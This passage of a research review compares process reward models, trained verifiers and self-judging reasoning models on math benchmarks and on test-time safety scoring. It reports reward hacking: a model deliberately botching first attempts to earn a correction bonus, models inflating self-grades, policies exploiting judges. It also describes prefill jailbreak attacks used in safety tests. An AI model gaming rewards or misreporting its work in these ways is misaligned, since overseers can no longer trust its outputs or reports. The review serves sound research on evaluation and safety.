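| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human step labels | 56.5 | 42% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 | 19% | 95% |

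The top three are prompted reasoning models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is an ordinary prompted chat model, and the other four are trained process reward models. All eight accept most of the error-free solutions and differ mainly in how many errors they find.

The last two rows show how much the labels matter, since both models started from the same base. Monte Carlo labels give credit to wrong steps that still lead to the right answer, and such steps are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set.

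ProcessBench, however, shows only that reasoning models are good critics of other, mostly weaker models. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B was among them, so the benchmark does not test self-judgement.

### Does learning to solve also teach judging?

To see where the judging ability comes from, Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on ProcessBench during training. Solving and judging improved together on all four problem sets. On the two easier sets, judging rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, ahead of solving.

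They also checked whether each model could solve the problems whose solutions it judged. From their counts, QwQ-32B judged 83% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, the figures were 73% and 31%. The link is far too strong to be chance, but it doesn't prove that being able to solve a problem makes a model better at judging solutions to it, or the reverse, because a difficult problem is harder both to solve and to judge. Either way, self-judgement is less reliable on the problems a model gets wrong, where it would be most useful.

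Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) later found no such transfer in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve competition problems, and its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 63.8 to 62.8. But the model hardly improved at solving either, gaining 2.5 points on one contest and losing 3.1 on another, so this is a weak test of whether the two skills rise together. Feng and colleagues also started from a base model, which has had little practice at following instructions, so part of the early rise they saw may have come from learning to answer the judging prompt properly. Developers can't assume that more practice at solving problems will keep improving a model's judgement.

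### Choosing among their own answers

The reranking test in *Is PRM Necessary?* addresses self-reward more directly. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each wrote up to 64 solutions to every problem in two years of the American AIME contest and in CNMO24, a Chinese olympiad set. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the CNMO24 scores imply that the set has 18. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model, and the solving model's own judgement of its solutions. When using the process reward model, they chose the solution whose weakest step scored highest.

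With 32 solutions per problem, QwQ-32B scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 with the vote, 86.7% with the process reward model and 90.0% with its own judgement. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the whole lead is a single problem. Converting all the percentages into problems solved, out of 78, gives a clearer picture:

| Selection from 32 solutions | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64 | 64 |
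| 72B process reward model | 64 | 63 |
| Model's own judgement | 67 | 66 |
| Perfect judge | 71 | 71 |

Self-judgement leads the vote by three problems for one model and two for the other. These leads could easily be luck. If two equally good selectors disagree on only three problems, one of them will win all three a quarter of the time. With 64 solutions, self-judgement's lead for QwQ-32B shrank to two problems.

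The process reward model did no better than a simple vote among the answers, even though it needs a 72-billion-parameter model to read every solution. A perfect judge would have added only seven problems to the vote's total, but self-judgement achieved some of that gain.

### Fifty-five solutions accepted, two of them right

Feng and colleagues also looked at individual hard problems, where the models judged their own solutions poorly. On one CNMO24 problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 2 of the 55 were, a precision of 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its solutions to the same problem, of which 10 were correct, a precision of 25.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model that is better at solving problems also judges its own solutions more reliably.

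The number of correct solutions available points to a different explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had written 19 correct solutions to that problem, so picking one of its 64 at random would have succeeded 29.7% of the time, slightly more often than picking one that it accepted. QwQ-32B had written only three. Adding up all the hard problems that the paper lists for each model shows the same thing:

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
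|---|---|---|
| Problems listed | 12 | 14 |
| Share of all solutions that were correct | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 33% | 35% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 22% | 21% |
| Precision | 3.4% | 18.3% |

The two models accepted correct and wrong solutions at almost the same rates, so DeepSeek-R1's precision was five times the other model's only because it had written more correct solutions. Both rejected about two thirds of their correct solutions.

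These figures probably show self-judgement at its worst, because the paper seems to have listed the problems that self-judgement got wrong. For QwQ-32B, the number of problems listed from each contest equals the number that its own judgement got wrong with 64 solutions.

That selection also helps explain how self-judgement can raise average accuracy while its precision on hard problems is so low. On AIME 2024, with 64 solutions per problem, QwQ-32B's own judgement got 27 problems right and the vote got 26. On the three problems it missed, it accepted 42 solutions, of which one was correct. But it had written no correct solutions to two of those problems and only three to the other, so a vote would almost certainly have failed on them too. The bad verdicts therefore didn't lower its score relative to the vote, and the gain came from one other problem. A wrong answer counts the same in the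 contest score whether the model accepted one bad solution or fifty. Precision matters more when a system can decline to answer, because users are then meant to treat the model's approval as a sign that they can rely on the answer.

### Process reward models that reason before scoring

The comparison was uneven because the reasoning models could write out a long analysis before judging a solution, while the process reward models scored each one in a single pass. Size doesn't explain the result, since QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters as the larger process reward model.

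Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, measured how much the written analysis helps. Their process reward model analyzes each step in writing, writes and runs a short program to check it, and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. For the third step of the jacket solution, the program could calculate 10% of the reduced price and get $6 instead of $8.

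This seven-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a version trained on the same 23,000 examples without the analysis or the programs. Averaging eight judgements raised the full model's score to 80.5. Most of the improvement came from the written analysis. With eight judgements, a model trained only on the analysis scored 78.8, and one trained only on the programs scored 69.6.

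So a trained judge can close much of the gap if it can reason before judging. But *GenPRM* is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because QwQ-32B wrote the analyses its judge was trained on. Even the 32-billion-parameter version, averaging eight judgements, scored 82.6, just below the 83.7 that Feng and colleagues reported for QwQ-32B. Training passed the reasoning model's ability on to a smaller judge, which is useful for reducing cost, but did not add to that ability.

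The judge that Fan and colleagues trained outscored QwQ-32B with only four billion parameters and no step labels. It reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. Training should still reinforce careful checking, because a judge that checks the steps carefully should be right about the answer more often. After training on 3,200 solutions, a Qwen3 reasoning model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored 79.4 and 79.3 when prompted, though the much older o1-mini scored higher than all three, at 87.9.

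Written reasoning was essential here too. In a test on the ordinary chat version of the same model, F1 rose by 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling the steps and by 0.7 when it gave the labels directly. Its explanations were less reliable than its labels. Two specialists checked 60 of its judgements and found that it located the first error correctly in 47, and also explained the error correctly in 38 of those.

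A much better F1 may do little for selection, however. Fan and colleagues had their judges choose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Selection from eight answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 reasoning model, untrained | 72.8% |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 73.3% |
| Perfect judge | 78.1% |

Training added 24.9 points of F1 but only half a point of accuracy. Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is harder than telling a good solution from a bad one, and the untrained model could already do much of the easier task. The untrained model also had the advantage of judging answers from an older model, so the table is weak evidence of how well it would choose among its own answers.

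### A newer judge that scores in one pass

A process reward model can also improve without writing anything. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, start from the observation that a reasoning model often notices a mistake and corrects it. Many process reward models treat everything after the first error as spoiled, which makes them a poor fit for such solutions. The new model instead estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and that it repairs reasoning that had gone wrong. The probability that the reasoning is sound after a step is then

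p(after) = p(before) × (1 − break) + (1 − p(before)) × repair

Suppose the jacket solution has a 95% chance of being sound after step 2. Step 3, with a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.1, lowers that chance to 10%. If the next step is the observation that the second discount applies to $60, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance recovers to about 82%. The score after each step depends on the steps before it, so a label for the final answer can also train the scores of earlier steps. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of OpenAI's human step labels with a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong.

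They compared a four-billion-parameter version with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM:

| Test | New model | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, average of six settings | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Best-of-N, average of six policies | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, average of six benchmarks | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| ProcessBench F1 | 65.8 | 70.5 |

The new model guides a search better, although it is worse at finding the first error. This is further evidence that ProcessBench scores do not reliably predict how useful a judge will be, and it weakens the argument that a low F1 makes a process reward model unnecessary. Beam search is also where single-pass scoring saves the most computation. But Gan and colleagues did not compare their model with a prompted reasoning model, so we do not know whether the newer design would have beaten self-judgement in Feng and colleagues'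 tests.

### Judging proofs at the frontier

All these judges look weaker on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. More than three quarters of the problems are open-ended and mostly ask for proofs, so a judge can't rely on knowing the final answer. Specialists spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification.

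On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, kept its lead with 45.4, down from 83.5, and GPT-5 scored 69.7. Being able to reason at length was not enough if the judge couldn't follow the mathematics. The weaker prompted judges accepted almost every step, including claims that the solution had proved for only one case.

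More thinking helped up to a point. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B labelled every step, raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgements made almost no difference, whereas averaging eight judgements in *GenPRM* raised the score by five points. With low effort, the model probably misses the same gaps in these proofs each time.

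*Hard2Verify* also tests self-judgement, by having the three models that wrote the solutions judge them as well. On most problems, each model labelled a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would match the share written correctly, but clearing it shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. It may be worse at spotting its own errors, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to spot.

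## Can training make a model's self-judgement good enough to replace a separate one?

The reasoning models in these comparisons judged their own solutions without being trained to do so. A developer can also train a policy to judge its own answers, which could make a second model unnecessary.

### Three meanings of "separate"

A "separately trained" judge can be separate in three ways. It may have its own weights and run as a second model beside the policy. It may have been trained on examples of judging as well as examples of solving. Or it may have learned from labels that came from a source other than the policy, such as reference answers or human graders.

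A judge can have any of these without the others. STAIR's process reward model has its own weights and training, but apart from the keyword rule, its labels are the policy's own ratings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that a learned judge can add detail to a training target without changing where the target came from. A second model trained on the policy's ratings therefore inherits the policy's consistent errors, whereas training the policy on known answers could correct them.

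Four recent systems combine the three kinds of separation differently. *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2025) and *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) both use reference answers to teach one model to solve problems and judge its solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) begins with grades from mathematicians. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) trains a separate judge without any outside labels.

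| Judge | Separate weights? | Trained to judge? | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B judging its own solutions | No | No | No labels for judging |
| Self-rewarding correction | No | Yes | Reference answers |
| LaSeR | No | Yes | Reference answers |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Only during training | Yes | Expert grades, later automated ones |
| STAIR's process reward model | Yes | Yes | The policy's ratings and a keyword rule |
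| Unsupervised process reward model | Yes | Yes | The judge's own base model |

### One model that solves, judges and revises

Xiong and colleagues wanted a model that would check its answer and rewrite it only if the check failed. When they only prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to review and correct its MATH-500 answers, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 51.4%. It corrected 1.4% of the answers and changed 15.4% from right to wrong, because it tended to change its answer whether or not the answer was right.

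To teach the model to judge, the researchers had it write 50 solutions to each training problem and evaluate each solution eight times. They kept only the evaluations that agreed with the reference answer. They also collected successful corrections of wrong solutions, then trained the model on about 32,000 of the resulting sequences. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

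The table compares the result with a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning and answers once. The last two columns show how well the trained model judged its own first attempts.

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | First attempt | Final answer | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 75.8% | 80.2% | 98.6% | 47.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 41.0% | 43.4% | 97.8% | 39.3% |
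| Minerva Math | 33.1% | 34.0% | 38.4% | 94.2% | 32.4% |

The model no longer changes its correct answers to wrong ones, but it accepts more than half of its wrong answers. Most of its first attempts on Minerva Math are wrong, so only about 42% of the attempts it accepts are correct. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve its judgement. It mostly traded errors of rejecting correct answers against errors of accepting wrong ones, and the best model became more lenient.

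A small change to the reward also led the model to exploit this set-up. When Xiong and colleagues added a bonus for correcting a wrong first attempt, the model learned to get the first attempt wrong so that it could correct it. After 150 training steps, 18.6% of its first attempts on MATH-500 were right, compared with 77.6% of its final answers.

They tested the need for separate weights on a version of Llama-3-8B, by training an outcome reward model on the same data as the combined model. The table gives results on the MATH benchmark:

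| Who answers | Who judges | Correct answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | Accuracy before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Separate reward model | 66.9% | 88.4% | 36.2% → 39.2% |
| Original model | Combined model | 67.0% | 86.7% | 36.2% → 38.9% |
| Combined model | Combined model | 70.0% | 76.4% | 37.1% → 40.3% |
| Combined model | Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 37.1% → 46.8% |

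The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both judges assess the same model's answers. Giving the judge separate weights made almost no difference. The combined model in the third row has higher final accuracy than the separate judge, mostly because its first attempts are better.

The third row also shows a weakness of self-judgement. The combined model missed 13.3% of the original model's wrong answers and 23.6% of its own. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the judging examples coming from the original model, which writes differently from the combined model. The same result would appear if the combined model had trouble recognising the kinds of mistakes it makes. Having the separate reward model judge the combined model's answers would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

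### LaSeR: a verdict in one token

A written check can double the cost of an answer. LaSeR replaces it with a single probability. After the model finishes a solution, the program looks up the probability that the next token would be a certain reserved symbol, one that ordinary text never contains. The score is

score = b × [log p(symbol) − c]

where c is the average log-probability of that symbol before training, and b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. For the Qwen models, c is −23 and b is 0.1.

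The formula comes from the same result that explains sharpening, in which a reward multiplies an output's probability by e^(reward/b) before rescaling. Suppose the output is a one-token verdict, and writing the symbol after a correct solution earns a reward of 1. The symbol's probability should then grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, from about one in 10 billion to about one in 440,000. That is still so small that rescaling changes almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues can leave the rescaling out. Solving for the reward gives the formula above.

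The researchers add a term to standard reinforcement learning that penalises the squared difference between the score and the true reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A log-probability of −13 for the symbol gives a score of 1, and −23 gives 0. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct". The model almost never writes the symbol, so learning to use it as a signal barely affects its solutions. When they instead trained the model to give the symbol a probability near 1 after correct solutions, its reasoning got markedly worse.

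The score needs at most one extra token at test time. Yang and colleagues measured its accuracy with an F1 like that of ProcessBench, but for verdicts on whole solutions, and averaged it over five mathematics benchmarks. For a model built on Qwen2.5-7B, this F1 was 79.6, compared with 49.2 for written self-judgements from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, the figures were 77.6 and 38.8.

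They also compared LaSeR with separate judges on the solutions of the model built from Open-Reasoner-Zero:

| Judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 76.8 |
| LaSeR, judging itself | 77.6 |
| Separate reward model, same base and same kind of data | 78.9 |

The last judge started from the same model as LaSeR and learned from 500,000 of the LaSeR model's solutions to the same training problems. Its lead over LaSeR comes almost entirely from one 30-problem contest, and LaSeR did slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. As in the Llama experiment, moving the judge into separate weights made little difference once the labels were the same.

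These F1 scores overstate how well either kind of judge selects solutions. They pool solutions to all the problems, so a judge can score well partly by recognising which problems are hard. Best-of-N needs a judge that can tell correct from wrong solutions to the same problem. On that test, LaSeR ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

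The score was much weaker outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on general reasoning questions, with a small language model checking the answers. The trained model's score ranked correct solutions above wrong ones 61% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, and 58% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers suggest this is because the model reasons less well in these subjects and the checker's labels were noisy. Noisy labels are a worse problem in safety, because there are no reference answers to check against.

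Even an accurate self-score was unsafe as the only reward for solving. In the main experiments, the training signal weighted the self-score at 10% and the verified reward at 90%. When Yang and colleagues rewarded solutions with the self-score alone, training collapsed after about 60 more steps. The policy found solutions that the score overrated, even though the researchers were still using true answers to correct the score.

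### Rewarding an honest grade in DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final number to check, so DeepSeekMath-V2 had to learn from judgements of the whole argument. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. They had a model write proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

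The team trained a verifier to critique a proof and predict its grade, with a reward of 1 minus the size of the grading error. The verifier could still earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaws it listed. So mathematicians also graded the critiques, and the team trained a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the grade. Once the verifier's reward included this check, the average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement.

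The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. Before training the generator to assess itself, Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and grade it in the same response. They report that the generator "tends to claim correctness" even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out the problem, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did. The paper doesn't give an error rate for these self-assessments. Khullar and colleagues found the same leniency when models wrote code and graded it in the same response.

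The remedy was to pay the generator for an accurate grade as well as for a good proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − size of error in self-grade) × quality of self-critique

The proof grade comes from the verifier, and so does the quality score for the self-critique. If the critique gets full marks, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
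|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the honest grade earns the highest reward, and a better proof always earns more than a worse one graded honestly. Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their grades because the grade was the reward. Under this scheme, an inflated grade lowers the generator's reward by up to 0.24. But the scheme doesn't reward caution. If a proof will get either 1 or 0, claiming 1 earns the highest expected reward whenever the generator's estimated chance of a 1 is above half.

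Training then alternated between the verifier and the generator. Each new generator started from the weights of the latest verifier, and the final generator both writes and verifies proofs. In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced the mathematicians' grades. The verifier criticised each proof many times, and further checks confirmed or rejected the flaws it reported. A proof with confirmed flaws got the lowest grade those flaws supported, and a proof with no valid flaw got 1. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure. If the verifier missed a flaw every time, the flawed proof would still enter the training data labelled as perfect.

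For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

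This is the best evidence that a trained model doesn't need a separate judge once it is in use, even for work that a simple program can't check. It doesn't show that a model can do without outside labels, because the model first learned to judge from experts' grades of both proofs and critiques. The paper also doesn't compare the final model's self-judgement with that of a separate verifier given the same computation.

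### Can a separate judge learn without outside labels?

Several methods avoid the cost of step labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives rough step labels from whether the final answer is correct, and adjusts the training to allow for errors in those labels. The resulting judge scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, not far below the 56.5 of a model trained on human step labels. However, the method still requires problems with known answers.

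Gadetsky and colleagues drop these as well. They take an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and insert a plus sign after each step of a solution that might be sound and a minus sign after the first step that might be wrong. The probabilities that the model gives to these signs show how plausible it finds each position for the first error. Suppose the model gives the four steps of the failed jacket solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60 for a plus sign. The probability that step 3 is the first error is then

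0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.60

and the probability that there is no error is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.15.

A model judges examples more reliably when it sees them alongside others, so the method scores about 13 solutions together, each with its proposed signs. The researchers then add a scoring head and a small set of trainable weights to the same language model, and train this judge to propose the positions that get the highest joint score. After training, the judge evaluates each solution separately.

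Joint scoring has a weakness similar to that of majority votes. The language model rates a pattern as more plausible the more often it repeats, so it gives very high scores when every solution has its first error at step 1, or when none has an error. Gadetsky and colleagues add a penalty when more than three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns. They also reward the judge for keeping some uncertainty, and set the strength of that reward by watching for collapse.

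The trained judge's average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model scored each solution separately without training. This supports STAIR's claim that a process reward model can be better than the self-judgements it is trained on, although the gain here also depends on scoring solutions together. The trained judge is still well below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a supervised judge half its size.

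In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised judge did about as well as nine supervised judges, but this test hardly distinguishes between judges. The unsupervised judge picked correct answers 60.1% of the time on average over three benchmarks, while the supervised judges scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect judge would have scored 69.1%. One of the nine supervised judges scored 60.0% even though its F1 on ProcessBench is only 28.4, according to Sun and colleagues.

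The reinforcement learning results are more surprising. The researchers trained policies with three different rewards, and for one of them they trained a second judge with the same design on human step labels. The table shows average accuracy on the same three benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified final answers | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| Judge trained on human step labels | 45.8%, then collapsed | Collapsed within 50 steps |
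| Unsupervised judge | 47.3% | 54.3% |

The judge with better labels was easier to exploit. With a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, both judges eventually failed. The policy trained with the human-labelled judge began to give empty answers after about 30 training steps, while the policy trained with the other judge began to stop after one sensible reasoning step at around 100. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained the difference. Accurate labels evidently don't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation when a policy is trained against it.

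None of these tests is self-reward in the strict sense, because the judge is a 14-billion-parameter model and the policies are other, mostly smaller models. A smaller policy may be learning from the larger model's knowledge. STAIR's process reward model didn't have this advantage, because it was initialized from the policy it was meant to judge.

### Why a preference implied by probabilities generalises worse

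DPO implies a preference based on how much a response's probability has risen, and this preference can also be used to judge responses. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that the same quantity also gives a score for each step, even when the model is trained only on labels for whole answers. These scores could serve as a process reward model without step labels, but Yang and colleagues found that the implied reward tends to grow with the length of a solution, and wrong solutions are usually longer.

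Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this implied reward with a scoring head. Both judges started from the same language models and learned from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so they differed only in how the reward was computed.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained both judges to rank replies that agreed with a statement above replies that disagreed. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the scoring head was still right every time, but the implied reward was right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

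This happens because the implied reward is a probability, and probabilities have to add up to 1. If training makes a reply more likely to begin with "Yes", it must make other openings less likely, including "Absolutely", which means the same thing. A scoring head instead computes its score from the model's internal representation of the whole reply. Replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one also raises the scores of similar replies.

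The gap was smaller with realistic data, and in one case it reversed. These are average accuracies for six models trained on general chat preferences:

| Test responses | Scoring head | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

So a scoring head is more accurate on new wording, but not necessarily on new subjects. Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular explanation, that the implied reward is less accurate because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implied reward was right 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scoring head, although the model couldn't produce a single valid route.

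How the system reads the judgement matters here, and separate weights are not essential. Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusions about a judge that is asked whether a response is good, with the probability it gives to "Yes" used as the response's score. LaSeR's score is closer to that design than to the implied reward, because it depends on one token after the solution rather than on the probability of every word in the solution.

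For STAIR, these results favour the scoring head over the preference implied by its DPO-trained policy, at least for responses that reword familiar content. They don't show that the head is better than a written self-grade. *STAIR* didn't test using the implied preference to choose answers, which would have needed no training beyond the DPO rounds.

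## Has scoring at test time made answers safer in other systems?

Beam search with a process reward model raised the goodness score of STAIR's final model from 0.88 to 0.94. That result comes from one judge and one policy. Several other safety systems also choose among answers at test time, using labels from GPT-4o, from a guard model or from the policy itself. Most of their papers report safer answers, but they define a safe step differently.

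### What makes a reasoning step safe?

A model may have to describe a danger in order to refuse. In the debate-class example, the reasoning might mention a harmful technique as a reason to refuse: "A bot like this could vary its wording to get past moderators, so I shouldn't help build it."

STAIR would give this step a high value because its step scores forecast how safe the final answer will be, based on the answers a step leads to. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead judges the reasoning itself. Its judge awards half a point for covering every key risk in a prepared summary and half a point for containing nothing harmful. The second rule forbids even speculating about techniques, so the step about moderators would probably lose that half point.

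Which rule is better depends partly on who can read the reasoning. *ARMOR* assumes that attackers see only the final answer, but a service that displays its reasoning needs the strict rule more.

Other labelling schemes make finer distinctions. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) sorts pieces of reasoning into harmful content, safe content, neutral content and questions about safety. For example, it labels a definition of a bomb as neutral and an instruction for exploiting a software vulnerability as harmful. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a higher reward the earlier the reasoning identifies the harm, and no reward if it never does.

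A judge that scores only final answers can miss harmful reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026) describes seven prompts on which two models' answers got different safety ratings. In two of them, the answer rated safer followed reasoning with a larger share of harmful steps (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). Seven prompts are too few to show how common this is, but the two cases show that step labels and answer labels can disagree about which response is safer.

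The meaning of a step is clearer for AI agents, whose steps are actions with consequences. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard, and its rules exclude actions that merely look unsafe. GPT-5.1 proposes labels where no reliable ones exist, and two people review them independently. Timing also matters, because a warning after the harm is too late. In tests for *StepSafe* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% in time.

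### Step labels from GPT-4o

ARMOR is the system most similar to STAIR. Its policy works out the user's real intent before deciding whether a request is safe, and GPT-4o scores each step against a known answer. A step that accurately states a harmful intent therefore earns a high score, so the model is not penalised for discussing danger.

The researchers trained a process reward model on about 7,000 of these scored examples and tested it on the prompts that were hardest for ARMOR. Without selection, 74% of the answers were safe. Beam search and best-of-N both raised this rate, which reached 92% with 16 samples. The paper doesn't compare the process reward model with the policy's own ratings.

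*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers a subtler kind of harm, in which an answer overlooks a risk in the situation. For example, if someone asks for help replying to a text while driving, an assistant that suggests a quick reply encourages a dangerous act. AURA labels a step as a safety violation if it introduces or relies on an action that is likely to cause harm. A step that assumes the driver can type should therefore count as a violation, while a warning about taking one's eyes off the road should pass.

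GPT-4o labelled about 15,000 solutions in this way, marking each step for safety and logical coherence. A second model checked the labels. People also reviewed a sample, but they judged the requests and the complete responses, so their review didn't test the step labels directly. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter process reward model on the labels.

At test time, the policy writes two answers and criticises them. It then writes up to eight new answers with that critique in its prompt, and the process reward model chooses the one with the best average step score. (As printed, the method marks errors with a 1 and picks the highest total, which would select the worst answer. The results suggest that the actual program reverses the sign.)

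The table averages results over five policies with seven to nine billion parameters. Higher figures are better in the first row, and lower figures are better in the others.

| Test | No selection | Step scores only | Self-critique and step scores, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at least as safe as the reference | 22% | 26% | 66% |
| Successful attacks, AURA's own test | 42% | 36% | 24% |
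| Successful attacks, CoSafe | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Successful attacks, STREAM | 18% | 14% | 10% |

On these figures, the step scores alone account for a small part of the gain in the first row and about half of the gain on CoSafe and STREAM, two sets of multi-turn attacks. Much of the gain would then come from the policy's own critique, which it uses as advice, not as a grade. But the paper's text describes the gain from self-critique as modest and gives figures that don't match its table, so the split is uncertain.

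The evidence for the overall improvement is stronger. Five people compared 100 pairs of answers and judged the selected answer safer in 81%. Accuracy on two general knowledge tests barely changed.

### The cost of checking every step

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, compared search methods at equal computing cost. Their policy was Llama 3 8B, and the judge was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier that they used as a process reward model. The attack forced each answer to begin with about ten tokens of compliance, such as the first words of a set of instructions, and left the policy to continue. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

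| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Every method helped, but best-of-N did much better than beam search or tree search. Best-of-N calls the judge once per answer, while the searches call it for every partial answer they consider, so even a judge an eighth of the policy's size added a lot of computation. Doubling the number of continuations in beam search from two to four cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 56% but took 2.6 times as much computation. Best-of-N cut the success rate to about 50% with less than a third of that computation.

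More lookahead in the tree search lowered the success rate from 90.6% to 87.5%. These percentages imply a test of 32 prompts, so the difference is a single prompt.

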